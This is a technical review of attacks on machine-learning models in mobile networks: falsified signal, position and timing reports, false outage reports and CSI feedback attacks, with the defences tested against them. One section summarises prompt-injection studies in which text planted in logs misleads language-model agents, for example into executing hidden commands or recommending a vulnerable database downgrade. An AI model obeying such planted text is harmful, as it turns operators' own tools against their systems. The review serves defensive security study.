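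The comparison isn't quite even, because replacing RSRP with random values destroys all its information, while adding a constant to every packet count preserves the order of the samples. Still, the result is unfavorable to an attacker with ordinary phone malware, who can send extra packets but cannot forge RSRP. The researchers suggest that an attacker could also change RSRP by keeping a phone connected to a weaker cell, but then the true CQI would probably fall too, and the model might be right to predict a lower one. Their experiment kept the correct CQI fixed, so it represents a false RSRP report better than a real drop in signal.

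An operator could run a similar test by shuffling one feature at a time and measuring how much accuracy drops. Data scientists often do this to learn which features a model relies on. If the most important features are reported by user devices, the operator can check those first for manipulation.

### What the two defences cost

The researchers tried two defences on the forest. The first, adversarial training, adds correctly labelled manipulated examples to the training data so that the model learns to give the right output for manipulated inputs. They applied each attack at every strength to 5% of the training set, then retrained the forest on the original and altered data together. The second defence, feature removal, is simpler. They retrained the forest without the features that the attack changes.

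They measured the cost of a defence by comparing the model's performance on clean data before and after:

T(M) = P(M) / P(M′)

Here P is a performance score such as accuracy, M is the original model and M′ is the defended one. A value of 1 means the defence does not reduce performance, and higher values mean the defended model performs worse than the original.

Adversarial training protected against all four attacks with a T of 1.01. Feature removal stopped every attack completely, with a T of 1.00 for the RSRP attack and 1.01 for the other three. If the score is accuracy, a T of 1.01 means a drop from 95% to about 94%.

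As expected, the removal stopped the attacks, since the model no longer used the falsified values. The more useful finding is that the forest did just as well without RSRP, even though it had relied heavily on it, presumably because the other features contained much of the same information. For instance, the amount of data assigned per resource block indicates which transmission format the base station chose, and the base station chooses the format from earlier CQI reports.

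If that explanation is right, the forest would still be somewhat exposed without RSRP, because it would rely indirectly on old CQI reports, which also come from the device. It would still use the device's remaining transmit power, which the device reports and the researchers did not attack. Its training labels are CQI values too, so an attacker who poisoned those would not need to alter the inputs.

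Both defences also require the operator to predict the attack. Feature removal requires knowing which feature the attacker will change, and adversarial training requires knowing roughly how the attacker will change it. The researchers set up each defence with this knowledge. An operator without it could identify the features that user devices report and remove as many of them as possible while keeping the model usable.

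### A model with little for devices to change

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a model that they call secure by design against attackers who control only devices. It assigns each connection to one of three slices, which are virtual networks that share equipment but offer different levels of service. One slice is for fast mobile broadband, one is for large numbers of simple sensors, and one is for services that need very reliable connections with little delay.

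The model is a neural network that takes as input eight features from the public DeepSlice dataset: the use case, device category, radio technology, day, hour, whether the service has a guaranteed bit rate, and the packet loss and delay the service tolerates. The network selected the correct slice every time on clean test data.

In one study, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew all eight features but could change only the day and hour, by choosing when to connect. They tried every combination of day and hour, and none changed any decision. The features that determine the slice, such as the tolerated delay, come from 5G specifications and the operator's settings, which a device cannot alter.

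The result supports basing decisions on values that attackers cannot write, but the case is fairly easy. A perfect score suggests that the slice follows almost mechanically from the other features, so a table of rules might work as well as a neural network. An attacker with a software radio might also be able to change the device category, which the experiment treated as fixed, because devices normally tell the network their own capabilities when they connect.

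### When the network needs the exposed input

Feature removal works when the remaining inputs can take over. In information theory, the quantity that matters is the conditional mutual information

I(Y; E | R)

where Y is the correct answer, E is the set of exposed inputs and R is the set of inputs that remain. It measures how much E still reveals about Y when the model already has R. In the CQI experiment it was apparently close to zero, even though the trained forest leaned on RSRP. A model's reliance on an input can therefore be a poor guide to what removing it would cost.

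A variant of the slicing experiment shows the opposite case. Apruzzese and colleagues considered a network insider who could change the tolerated loss and delay. Changing the loss alone had no effect, but even small changes to the delay, alone or with the loss, reduced accuracy. Removing both features stopped the attack but gave a T of 1.50, equivalent to accuracy falling from 100% to about 67%. Adversarial training preserved performance on clean data but gave little protection. Although this attacker is an insider, removing the features would reduce accuracy just as much if devices wrote them.

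Some models would have no inputs left if device-reported data were removed. In one experiment, a device's past channel quality indicator (CQI) reports are the only input for predicting its next one. A coverage map needs both a position and a signal strength, and the base station can't supply either for a place it doesn't reach.

In other cases, the operator can replace the input with one that the network measures. Devices send known patterns, called sounding reference signals, from which a base station can estimate the quality of the radio channel. Mayhoub and colleagues describe work that passes such estimates to an xApp. A device could still distort its transmission, but the base station would calculate the estimate. The substitute is incomplete because it does not include interference at the device, which CQI is meant to capture.

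If the operator must keep an input that devices report themselves, the remaining options are to check it against other evidence or limit how much one device can affect the result. Al-Eryani proves that, under certain conditions, a few trusted counters are enough to keep a cell-load monitor reliable.

### Text that reaches language models

The inputs discussed so far are numbers or short lists of cells, so an attacker can do little with them except supply a wrong value. Language models also read text. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) warns that agents built on these models would read text from system logs and device metadata. An attacker could attempt prompt injection by placing instructions in that text in the hope that the agent follows them. The warning is an argument about future networks and is not based on a measured attack.

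Attackers often need altered firmware to falsify numbers, but they can often falsify text without it. An ordinary app can choose which domain names a phone looks up, and an operator's servers may log those names. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes the same problem in cloud services, where a provider that accurately records what clients send also passes strings written by attackers to every system that reads the log.

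Text planted in computer security logs can mislead a language model that analyses them. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added misleading text to synthetic logs and had GPT-4o mini analyse them. Telling the model to ignore its instructions never made it label an attack as harmless. Text falsely attributed to a security administrator succeeded for 68% of malicious entries when the model had no defences. Summaries were easier to corrupt. When the planted text combined a fake end-of-log marker with a harmless verdict, 96% of summaries left out or played down the attack. Across all tests, the planted text succeeded on average 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence, which restricted the model to fixed answers.

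Manipulated inputs are more dangerous when the model can act on them. In the active mode of the *LogJack* benchmark (2026), Llama 3.3 70B carried out commands hidden in cloud logs in 86.2% of trials. *NetInjectBench* (2026) is closer to mobile networks because it tests agents with tools for network operations. Defences based on prompts or a second language model reduced unsafe actions but did not eliminate them.

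Attackers can mislead AI agents that read logs without putting obvious commands in them. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, sent requests that caused errors and planted a plausible but wrong explanation in the resulting logs. In one such explanation, they recommended returning a database program to an older version with a known security flaw. The attack worked against agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and got past two commercial filters for prompt injection. Newer models may resist these attacks better, and none of the experiments used a mobile network's own logs.

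The most promising defence is again to remove the exposed input. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that removes user-written text from telemetry before the agent reads it. The filter blocked their attacks without reducing the agent's normal performance, because diagnosing a fault rarely depends on what a user typed. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) replaces free text with references that the agent cannot read as instructions. No injection succeeded in 50 trials of each configuration, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

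Security logs are harder to protect because the text an attacker sends is often the evidence of the attack, so a model that never sees it may miss the intrusion. Pandey and Bhujang recommend recording who wrote each field and requiring the model to cite specific fields whenever it classifies an event as harmless.

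## False location reports

Three research groups have tested how false positions affect one kind of model, which takes the positions of all users as input and sets the power each base station uses to serve each user.

### From positions to transmit power

In massive MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output), a base station has many antennas and uses them together to send separate signals to several users at once. The users share the station's power. More power gives one user a clearer signal, but it leaves less for the others and adds to their interference. The SINR of user k is

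γₖ = ρₖaₖ / (Σᵢ ρᵢbᵢₖ + σ²)

Here ρₖ is the power assigned to user k, and aₖ describes how strongly the wanted signal arrives. The sum is the interference from signals sent to users in every cell, where bᵢₖ describes how strongly the signal for user i reaches user k. The last term, σ², is noise.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in a Massive MIMO* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) used a public dataset of simulated solutions to this problem. The simulated network has four square cells, each 250 metres wide with a 100-antenna base station and five users. The best solution maximises the product of all users' SINRs while keeping the total power in each cell to at most 500 milliwatts. This protects weak users, because a single SINR near zero would make the whole product small.

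Conventional methods can solve this exactly, but they need measurements of every user's radio channel, and users may have moved before the calculation finishes. A neural network trained on 329,000 solved examples can estimate the powers from positions alone. Sahay, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO*, cite savings of up to 99.9% in running time. The process has four steps:

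1. Each of the 20 devices determines its position by satellite and sends it to the network.
2. The network combines the 20 pairs of coordinates into a list of 40 numbers.
3. A neural network for each cell reads all 40 numbers and returns a power for each of the cell's five users, along with the total.
4. The base station transmits at those powers.

The neural networks use device positions in place of radio channels to set the powers, so a device that reports a false position gets the power suited to that position instead of its real one. One false position can also change the powers in all four cells, because every cell's neural network takes the whole list of positions as input.

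### Small shifts by an attacker who knows the model

Manoj and colleagues tried to make the neural network return an infeasible answer, meaning one in which the powers for a cell add up to more than the limit:

Σₖ ρ̂ₖ > 500 mW

Here ρ̂ₖ is the predicted power for user k. The attacker first works out, for each of the 40 coordinates, whether raising or lowering it would increase the predicted total. The simplest attack then moves every coordinate by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

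x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Σₖ ρ̂ₖ)

Each device appears to move by ε along both axes, a distance of √2 · ε. The strongest attack, projected gradient descent, takes 40 smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one, but never moves a coordinate further than ε from its true value.

The researchers tested a small neural network with 6,981 parameters and a large one with 202,373. They also compared two ways of aiming the antennas. Maximal ratio (MR) strengthens the signal at the intended user, while the more complex M-MMSE method also accounts for interference. All 500 test cases had feasible answers before the attack.

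| Neural network | Aiming method | Stated shift per device | Infeasible after random shifts | Infeasible after the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | MR | 42 cm | 2% | 46% |
| Small | MR | 57 cm | 5% | 67% |
| Small | M-MMSE | 28 cm | 7% | 63% |
| Large | MR | 14 cm | 4% | 47% |
| Large | MR | 28 cm | 9% | 85% |
| Large | M-MMSE | 28 cm | 8% | 90% |

The abstract gives a maximum of 86%, but the detailed results reach 90%. Random shifts of the same size had little effect, so the attack depends on choosing the right direction for each coordinate.

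To choose those directions, the attacker needs the trained neural network and the true position of every device. The attacker also needs a way to change all 40 coordinates. *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2022), a longer version of the study, describes this attacker as a worst case, useful mainly for testing defences.

Transfer attacks, designed on a substitute model, were less reliable. In the 2021 experiments, shifts designed on the small network made 25% to 59% of the large network's answers infeasible with MR, compared with 9% to 22% for random shifts. With M-MMSE they made 9% to 13% infeasible, no better than random shifts. When the researchers swapped the two networks in the longer study, the attack never reached 10%. Even these tests favoured the attacker, who trained the substitute on the same dataset as the real model.

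The success rates are also a poor measure of how much service users lose, because a total of 501 milliwatts counts as infeasible just as 900 would. Sahay and colleagues write that the powers in the training examples always add up to exactly the limit. If so, correct answers are exactly at the limit, and a slight error can push the total over it.

The longer study also measures harm more directly, by changing the attacker's aim to lowering the users' combined spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of spectrum. In the small network with MR, the median fell from about 50 to about 45 bits per second per hertz, a noticeable loss of about 10%, but the network still worked.

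### Centimetres or tens of metres

The distance the devices appeared to move in these experiments is unclear. Manoj and colleagues measure ε in metres, so an ε of 0.1 means a shift of 14 centimetres. Sahay and colleagues used the same dataset but rescaled the coordinates before attacking them, so one unit of ε was about 145 metres. On that scale, an ε of 0.1 shifts each device's apparent position by about 21 metres and an ε of 0.4 by 82 metres.

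The larger scale seems more plausible for both studies. A user's best power should hardly change over 14 centimetres, and a model that failed after such small shifts would probably fail in ordinary use, since satellite positioning is often off by a metre or more. This is an inference from the results, and only the first study's code could confirm or refute it.

In the longer study, Manoj and colleagues argue that a base station could not detect the shifts because they are smaller than normal satellite positioning errors. They add that a rough position estimate made independently of the device might expose larger shifts. If the true shifts were tens of metres in a cell 250 metres wide, the attack would be much easier to detect than the paper suggests.

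### One device that claims to be farther away

Apruzzese and colleagues attacked a model built from the same dataset, but their attacker controlled one device out of 20 and did not know the model. The attacker guessed that a device farther from its base station would receive more power. The device stayed where it was but reported increasing distances, in eight steps from 0 to 300. The paper gives no unit for these distances. They are probably not metres from the base station, since the corners of a 250-metre cell are only 177 metres from its centre.

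The attacker's spectral efficiency rose by about 3%, while the other four users in the cell lost between 3% and 20%. Users in neighbouring cells noticed only slight changes. Spectral efficiency grows with the logarithm of signal quality:

SE = log₂(1 + γ)

A user with a spectral efficiency of 2.5 has an SINR of about 4.7. Raising that efficiency by 3% requires an SINR about 6% higher, while a 20% loss means that the SINR has fallen to 3, a drop of more than a third. The attack is therefore fairly effective at slowing down other people's connections but does little to speed up the attacker's own.

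The researchers then added a second attacker in another cell. Both attackers did better than the other users in their own cells, and the network as a whole lost capacity, including in the two cells that had only honest devices. The effects of the two attackers were not simply additive, however, and the average in some cells rose slightly.

In all these tests, the model gave the correct powers for the positions it received. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the attack damages the service without fooling the model in the machine-learning sense.

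They also compare their results with those of Manoj and colleagues, to whom they attribute losses in spectral efficiency of up to 60% for an attacker who knows the model and 20% for one who does not. But the 2021 paper by Manoj and colleagues measured only the share of infeasible answers, not spectral efficiency, so it can't support the claim that one device did about as much damage as an attacker who moved all 20.

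| | Attacker who knows the model | Attacker with one device |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates changed | All 40 | 2 |
| Model's answer | Wrong for the positions it received | Right for the positions it received |
| Main result | 46% to 90% of answers infeasible | Other users in the cell lose 3% to 20% |
| What could reveal the attack | Adding up the powers | An independent estimate of the position |

The two attacks show that a model can be accurate and still easy to exploit. The attack by Manoj and colleagues exploits errors in the neural network, so it would fail against a program that always found the right powers for a given set of positions. The one-device attack would work against that program too. It is also much easier to carry out, because the attacker needs only a rough idea of what the model does and a device that can report a false position.

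### Defences inside the model

The simplest defence is to scale the powers down when their total exceeds the limit. If the limit is 500 milliwatts and a neural network returns powers that add up to 600, the base station can multiply each by 500/600. The longer study by Manoj and colleagues found that this recovers only part of the lost performance, because the users' shares are still wrong.

The same study tested adversarial training with deliberately shifted positions. With the large network, M-MMSE and a stated shift of 28 centimetres, the training cut the strongest attack's success rate from 91% to at most about 25%. With the small network, MR and a shift of 42 centimetres, the rate fell from 48% to under 1.5%. Random shifts no longer caused infeasible answers, and the researchers saw no loss of performance on true positions. Combined with scaling, adversarial training reduced the loss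 in spectral efficiency from about 5 bits per second per hertz to about 1.

Sahay and colleagues found adversarial training much less effective against larger shifts. They instead trained an autoencoder to recover the original positions from shifted ones, and used it to filter the power model's inputs. In one test with the large network and M-MMSE, the attack moved devices by up to about 100 metres and made 99% of the model's outputs infeasible. The filter reduced this to 24%, but the attacker did not know about the filter. Filtering added less than a millisecond to each calculation.

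The filter had a cost, however:

| Neural network | Aiming method | Infeasible without attack or filter | Infeasible without attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | M-MMSE | 5.3% | 14.6% |
| Small | MR | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Large | M-MMSE | 9.2% | 20.6% |
| Large | MR | 6.0% | 2.7% |

(The small network here is a different design from the one that Manoj and colleagues used.)

In the test where the filter left 24% of answers infeasible, it would have left about 21% infeasible without any attack. Most of the remaining failures therefore seem to come from the filter. It passes all 40 coordinates through a layer of only 16 numbers, so it has to discard detail when users' positions are unrelated. Discarding detail may be how it removes the attack, but it may also blur true positions. Counting infeasible totals would not show whether each user still got the right share.

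None of these defences stops a device from falsely claiming to be at the edge of its cell, because an honest device there would send the same report. A model that ignored such claims would give honest users at the edge too little power. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that verifying reported positions would stop their attack, but warn that the checks require a lot of resources, that attackers can sometimes defeat them, and that the extra work could cancel out the benefit of using machine learning.

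### Checking a position from a satellite

Operators have a strong reason to verify the positions of devices that connect by satellite. One satellite can serve several countries, and the network has to connect each device to a core network that can handle emergency calls, public warnings, lawful interception and charging where the device is. During the standards work, Samsung warned that someone might report a false location to reach a core network in another country.

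3GPP's *NW verified UE location (Thales)* (2022) records an email discussion from August and September 2022, during work on Release 18 of the mobile standards. By then, 3GPP's working group had agreed that the network would consider a device's satellite-based position verified if it matched the network's own estimate to within 5 to 10 kilometres, roughly the size of a large cell on the ground. An earlier 3GPP study had recommended that the network make its estimate independently of the location the device reports.

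One of the main candidates for making that estimate was the multi-round-trip-time method. It measures the distance to the device several times as the satellite moves. Leaving out the known delay between the ground station and the satellite, each measurement works like this:

1. The network sends a signal at time t₁.
2. The device receives it at t₂ and sends its own signal at t₃.
3. The network receives that signal at t₄.
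4. The network calculates the distance as d = c · [(t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂)] / 2, where c is the speed of light.

One distance measurement places the device on a circle on the Earth's surface, centred on the point directly below the satellite. A second measurement a few seconds later, after the satellite has moved, gives another circle. The two circles usually cross at two points, one on each side of the satellite's path. Further measurements along the same path do little to show which point is correct. Thales, which moderated the discussion, therefore proposed accepting a reported position if it matched at least one of the possible positions.

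A weakness of the method is that only the device knows how long it waited between t₂ and t₃, although the network measures t₁ and t₄ itself. Altered firmware could report a false waiting time, and an error of 10 microseconds changes the calculated distance by 1.5 kilometres. To support a false position, the device would have to report a waiting time consistent with that position for every measurement, which is fairly simple to calculate if it knows the satellite's orbit.

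MediaTek proposed a version of the check that depends even more on the device. The device would calculate its timing advance from its own position and the satellite's orbit, and would report this value several times over a few seconds. If the device used a false position in the calculation, the timing values would agree with that position, and the network would be checking the false position against values derived from it.

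### The argument over device-reported timing

In 3GPP's follow-up discussion, *NW verified UE location (Thales)* (October 2022), companies disagreed about whether the network could trust such timing values. Their comments are not adopted rules.

Qualcomm argued that the network should trust timing advance because a function defined by 3GPP generates it and the device sends it after security is active. It did not argue the same for the position from the device's satellite receiver, because 3GPP does not define that receiver. Ericsson replied that timing advance was "super simple for a UE to fake", as were most of a device's own measurements. It added that a device could refuse to report a measurement if it knew the network would use it for verification.

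Ericsson's argument is stronger on this point because active security does not stop altered firmware from writing a false value. 3GPP's definition of the function matters only if the device runs the function as defined.

ZTE gave a different reason for trusting the reported timing advance. The network also uses timing advance to schedule a device's transmissions, so a false value could interrupt the device's own service. This would deter large falsifications but possibly not smaller ones, because scheduling slots can last a millisecond, while a 10-kilometre change in the distance to the satellite alters the round trip by only 67 microseconds. A device could also transmit at the correct time and falsify only the report.

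In the earlier discussion, NEC had asked the more basic question of how malicious the standard should assume devices to be, and how far they can tamper with their location. Which checks are useful depends on the answer. A timing check can expose an unmodified phone with a bad satellite-derived position, because its measured delays will not match, but it may not expose altered firmware that falsifies both position and timing. Most of the companies that responded in October supported asking SA3, 3GPP's security group, which values the network could trust.

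Other proposals relied less on timing reports, but each had limits:

- **The satellite beam.** Apple suggested using the beam that serves the device to identify the country. This works only if the beam covers a single country.
- **The angle of the signal.** Intel doubted that this would help, because the satellite relays all the signals and the angle may look the same for every device in the cell.
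- **Nearby cells on the ground.** ZTE and Deutsche Telekom wanted devices to report any ground-based networks they could detect. Several companies objected that satellite users often have no such coverage. The device also writes this report itself, and cells broadcast their identities publicly, so an attacker could copy them.

ZTE suggested marking devices as reliable after a check so that the network could check them less often, while NEC wanted a successful check to count only for a limited time. A time limit is safer, because a device that passes one check could later start sending false locations.

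### What a 5 to 10 kilometre tolerance allows in a city

The tolerance suits its purpose of telling countries apart, but it would do little to protect a model that works at the scale of a street or a small cell. If the network's estimate is exactly right, a device can claim to be anywhere within a circle of area

A = πr²

A tolerance of 5 kilometres allows false positions across about 79 square kilometres, roughly three-quarters of the area of Paris, and a tolerance of 10 kilometres allows them across about 314. A phone at Notre-Dame could claim to be at the Eiffel Tower, about 4 kilometres away, and pass the check. Any error in the network's own estimate could let the phone claim a position even farther from its true one.

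The four cells in the power allocation experiments form a square 500 metres wide. Its opposite corners are about 700 metres apart, so every false position within it would pass. A circle with a 5-kilometre radius has room for more than 1,200 cells of that size, and one with a 10-kilometre radius has room for about 5,000.

Networks on the ground can check positions more closely, because they know which cell serves the device and can use timing advance to estimate its distance. In the basic 5G configuration, one step of timing advance corresponds to about 78 metres. If a device 50 metres from its base station claims to be 150 metres away, the error is little more than one step, which reflections from buildings could also explain. An attacker with altered firmware could hide that difference by transmitting slightly late.

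## False signal measurements

An MDT log entry pairs a position with a signal strength, and altered firmware can falsify either one. A false position makes the network direct service to the wrong place, while a false signal strength can make it repair a cell that never failed.

### An outage that never happened

Ijaz and colleagues describe how false reports can trigger outage compensation when no cell has failed:

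1. The attacker's devices stay in an area with good coverage, connected to a working cell.
2. They write a very low RSRP into their MDT reports.
3. The network concludes that the cell has failed.
4. Outage compensation raises the transmit power of the cells around it.
5. The supposedly failed cell is still transmitting, so the extra power reaches its users as interference.

Step 4 helps in a real outage because the neighbours' signals replace the missing one, but in a false outage they interfere with a working cell. Suppose a user receives the serving cell at −80 dBm, with interference at −90 dBm and noise at −100 dBm, giving an SINR of about 9.6 dB. If the attacker's devices, by sending only a few false measurements, cause the neighbours to raise their power by 6 dB, the SINR falls to about 3.9 dB and the user's spectral efficiency drops from 3.3 to 1.8 bits per second per hertz.

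Ijaz and colleagues show the loss of SINR on a map but do not quantify it. They argue that other self-organizing functions, including automatic adjustment of handover settings, are vulnerable to the same attack. A coordinated group of devices might even keep the network switching between configurations indefinitely. Their simulation covers only the outage case.

The attack requires control of the radio firmware. The researchers cite OsmocomBB, open-source baseband software, as evidence that this is possible on smartphones. But OsmocomBB implements 2G on a few old models, so it is weak evidence for current phones. The researchers consider cheap connected sensors the more likely target because such devices often have no additional security software.

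### A filter for false outage reports

The researchers also designed a filter and tested it in a simulated network with 1,000 users in one square kilometre. They switched off three base stations by setting their transmit power to zero. Users of those stations had weak signals and reported them, while attackers connected to working stations falsely reported weak signals. Each report contained the user's coordinates and the RSRP and RSRQ of the serving cell and its six strongest neighbours.

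The filter's first stage uses an autoencoder trained on normal reports to detect reports that suggest an outage, real or fake. It flags any report that the autoencoder reproduces with an error above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold from the proportion of outage reports in the data, which they knew because they had created the outages. An operator would have to guess that proportion. The autoencoder and an alternative method based on decision trees both became less accurate as more cells failed.

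The second stage separates real outages from fake ones by location. When a cell fails, everyone in its area loses service together, so real reports form clusters, whereas fake ones may be scattered. The local outlier factor (LOF) measures how isolated a report is:

LOF(p) = average density around the neighbours of p / density around p

A value near 1 means that report p lies in a cluster about as dense as its surroundings, and a much higher value means that it is isolated. The researchers fitted this second stage to the locations of real outage reports, and it then correctly classified 86% of real reports and 88% of fake ones. These rates don't include any mistakes made in the first stage.

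The 86% may also be due in large part to the method's "contamination" parameter, which the researchers set to 0.15. In common implementations, this value places the boundary so that about 15% of the training examples fall outside it. Those examples were real outage reports, so the filter should reject roughly 15% of similar reports, and it rejected 14%.

Rejecting genuine reports at that rate matters because an outage produces so many of them. Suppose a cell failure affects 330 of the 1,000 users, and another 10 devices send false reports. At the published rates, the filter would reject about 9 of the 10 false reports along with about 46 genuine ones. The researchers suggest either verifying a suspected attacker or blocking it immediately, depending on the severity. In this example, immediate blocking would mostly affect honest subscribers who had just lost service.

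### Ten neighbours as proof of an outage

Ijaz and colleagues summarise the second stage as a simple rule that reports of poor signal indicate an attack if fewer than ten neighbouring devices in the area make them. The published rates of 86% and 88% don't measure how well this rule works. They say that ten neighbours worked well when they tuned the filter, but the run that produced those rates used 15. LOF also doesn't count the devices reporting poor signal, since its neighbour setting determines how many nearby reports go into the density calculation.

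Taken literally, the rule can be satisfied by ten colluding devices in one area (eleven if a device doesn't count as its own neighbour). The simulation has 1,000 users in nine cells, an average of about 110 per cell, so an attacker needs to control roughly a tenth of one cell's devices.

The rule also fails honest users. The researchers justify it on the grounds that obstacles weaken the signal in similar ways over short distances, so neighbours should report similar values. But someone in a basement may have no signal while the people upstairs have plenty, and the rule would treat that person as an attacker. In a village with eight active devices, even a complete outage could not produce ten reports.

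A more basic problem is that the filter relies on locations reported by the devices it is checking. An attacker with ten altered modems in one room could report positions spread along a street to imitate the users of a failed cell. In the test, the users who sent fake reports lied about signal strength but gave their true positions, so the test did not cover this attack.

The researchers propose drones as an additional check. An operator would keep drones carrying ordinary phones at selected cell sites and send the nearest one to the place named in a suspicious report. If the drone also found weak signal, the network would start its repairs. If it found good signal, the network would block the reporting devices from influencing its automatic functions. The researchers did not test the idea, and they acknowledge that waiting for the drone would prolong a real outage.

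A drone's measurement would be independent of the suspected devices, which is an advantage over the filter, but the network sends a drone only when a small fraction of a cell's reports look abnormal. A group of compromised devices large enough to pass as a real outage would not trigger a flight. A drone above the rooftops also can't confirm what a phone receives in a basement. Someone with a single altered device could keep the drones busy by reporting dead spots around the city.

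### One false CQI a minute

Outage detection combines reports from many devices. A single false value has a different effect on a model that follows one device over time, because the value stays in the model's memory.

Apruzzese and colleagues tested this with models that predict a device's next CQI from its last 30 reports, one per second. They used measurements of a commercial 5G network in Ireland. They trained a separate model for each of two 20-minute recordings, one from a stationary device that was downloading and one from a device that was streaming in a moving car. Each model was a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network designed for sequences. It learned from the first ten minutes, then predicted the CQI for the other ten while updating itself after every new report.

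Once a minute, the attacker replaced the true CQI with a false one. In one version the false value was always 0, the lowest possible, and in the other it was within 3 of the true value. Both versions increased the model's accumulated error compared with a run on clean data, and the zeros increased it much more. The researchers show the increase only in graphs.

The ten false reports in ten minutes were fewer than 2% of the total. But each one stayed among the last 30 reports for 30 seconds, so about half of all predictions used a history containing a false value. The model also learned from every false report, and the effect of that training could last longer than 30 seconds.

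An isolated zero should be fairly easy to catch. If a link falls from 12 to 0 and returns to 12 a second later, a filter that compares each value with those on either side could remove the zero, but it would also add a short delay and remove some genuine dips. A false value within 3 of the truth would be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation, but such values also did less damage. The researchers tested no defence against these false values and expected that one that didn't impair normal performance would be difficult to find.

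The harm to other people was probably small, because each model followed one device and the errors appear to fall on the attacker's own link. They would matter to an operator that had promised that device a certain quality of service, or to neighbours if they caused the base station to waste spectrum.

### A signal that the classifier misreads

Habler and colleagues attacked the classifier that helps the traffic steering software decide which devices need attention. This classifier is a random forest that rates a device's signal as excellent, good, average or poor. The researchers wanted it to classify an excellent signal as poor, so that the network would keep reacting to a device that already had good service.

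They used HopSkipJump, a method that needs only the classifier's final answers:

1. Start with two examples, one that the classifier calls poor and one that it calls excellent.
2. Search between them, halving the gap each time, for the point where the answer changes.
3. Try small variations around that point to estimate which way the boundary runs.
4. Move along the boundary towards the excellent example and repeat.

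In the published example, the forest classifies the final signal as poor, although it is excellent by the thresholds that experts had set for the categories. The researchers say the process can generate many such signals, but they illustrate only one and report no success rate.

The experiment also gave the attacker advantages that a phone would not have. Habler and colleagues had only an offline version of the steering software with a fixed, simulated dataset, so no device moved and no cell responded. Both starting examples came from the classifier's training set. The search also received the classifier's outputs, whereas a phone in the researchers' scenario learns only whether its serving cell has changed. Such searches can need thousands of attempts. At one attempt per second, 1,000 would take about 17 minutes, during which the true signal and the load on the cells would change.

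An attacker who can write any RSRP could more simply report a poor signal. The classifier would correctly call it poor, and the network would respond in the same way. Searching for values that fool the classifier is useful mainly if a person or a rule also checks the reports against the experts' thresholds, because the values it finds look excellent by that standard. The training labels came from the same thresholds, so a network that applied them directly would not make this mistake, though it would still accept a false report of a poor signal.

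Habler and colleagues describe a poisoning attack but did not run it. The attack uses the model's internal gradients, which a device cannot access in their classification of attackers.

Aizikovich and colleagues ran the steering software live in a closed-loop simulation, where one cell that falsified its performance data attracted on average 248.5% more devices than it should have. A phone can misreport only its own signal, so this result does not show that a few phones could have the same effect. Their detector distinguished trustworthy cell reports from untrustworthy ones with 99.2% accuracy.

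### Misreporting to a scheduler

False channel reports were a potential problem before networks used machine learning. Every base station has a scheduler, which decides many times a second which devices receive data and in which blocks of spectrum. A common design, proportional fair scheduling, serves the device with the highest value of

rₖ / Tₖ

where rₖ is the rate that device k could receive now, judged from its CQI, and Tₖ is its average rate in the recent past. The design takes advantage of moments when a device's link is good, while the division by Tₖ stops devices with good links from taking everything.

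Suppose a device whose link supports CQI 5 reports 15. In 3GPP's basic table, this raises rₖ from about 0.9 to 5.6 bits per radio symbol, so the device's priority jumps more than sixfold. Whether the advantage lasts depends on how the base station calculates Tₖ:

- If it counts all the data it sends, the average soon rises and the priority falls back.
- If it counts only data that the device confirms receiving, the average stays low, because the device can't decode transmissions at that speed. The device keeps its priority and wastes the blocks.

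Base stations usually choose a slower format after repeated failures, which limits the second attack. The device could falsely confirm that it had received the data, but its average would then rise and it would lose its priority. Because these rules are simple, an engineer can work out in advance how a false report will affect them, but doing so is much harder with a learned scheduler.

CQI is a single number, but a massive MIMO base station needs far more detailed channel state information (CSI), which describes how the signal from each antenna reaches the device. The base station uses the CSI to aim all users' signals together, so a false report from one device can degrade other users' connections.

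*Vulnerability and Protection of Channel State Information in Multiuser MIMO Networks* (Tung, Han and colleagues, 2014) studies this weakness in Wi-Fi access points, the counterpart of base stations. The access points relied on channel estimates that their clients sent in plain text, and the paper proposes two attacks that forge these estimates. *WHACK* (Meneghello and coauthors, 2024) presents an attack built specifically for compressed feedback, which describes the channel in fewer bits to save radio capacity. *Tampering Attacks on CSI Feedback Reports in 5G New Radio* (Timilsina and Krunz, 2025) addresses the reports that 5G devices send.

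### Channel feedback compressed by a neural network

Many mobile networks transmit to devices on one frequency and receive on another, so the base station can't infer the outgoing channel from the incoming signal. The device has to measure the channel and send back a description. Mobile standards bodies have studied using machine learning to compress this description. A neural network on the device, called an encoder, turns the measurement into a short string of bits, and a matching decoder at the base station reconstructs the channel from them.

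Attacks on this arrangement date back at least to 2020, when Liu, Guo and colleagues published *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*, in which they altered the measurement just before it entered the encoder. In *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker outside the device who transmits while the base station is sending pilots, the known signals from which a device measures its channel. An uncompromised phone then measures its channel incorrectly, encodes that measurement correctly and sends bits that arrive without errors.

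They measured the damage as the error in the reconstructed channel relative to the channel itself:

NMSE = ‖H − Ĥ‖² / ‖H‖²

Here H is the true channel and Ĥ is the base station's reconstruction. In one test, the attacker transmitted with about 40% of the pilots' energy. Ordinary random interference of that strength gave an error of −10.31 dB, or about 9% of the channel's energy. The designed signal gave an error of 0.84 dB, or about 121%. An error above 100% means the base station would have been more accurate if it had assumed the channel was zero.

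The attacker knew the encoder, the decoder and the pilot sequence. It did not know the current state of any channel and needed only statistics about the surroundings. The paper also reports that the signal that most distorts the phone's measurement may not be the one that most distorts the base station's reconstruction, because compression removes some errors and changes others.

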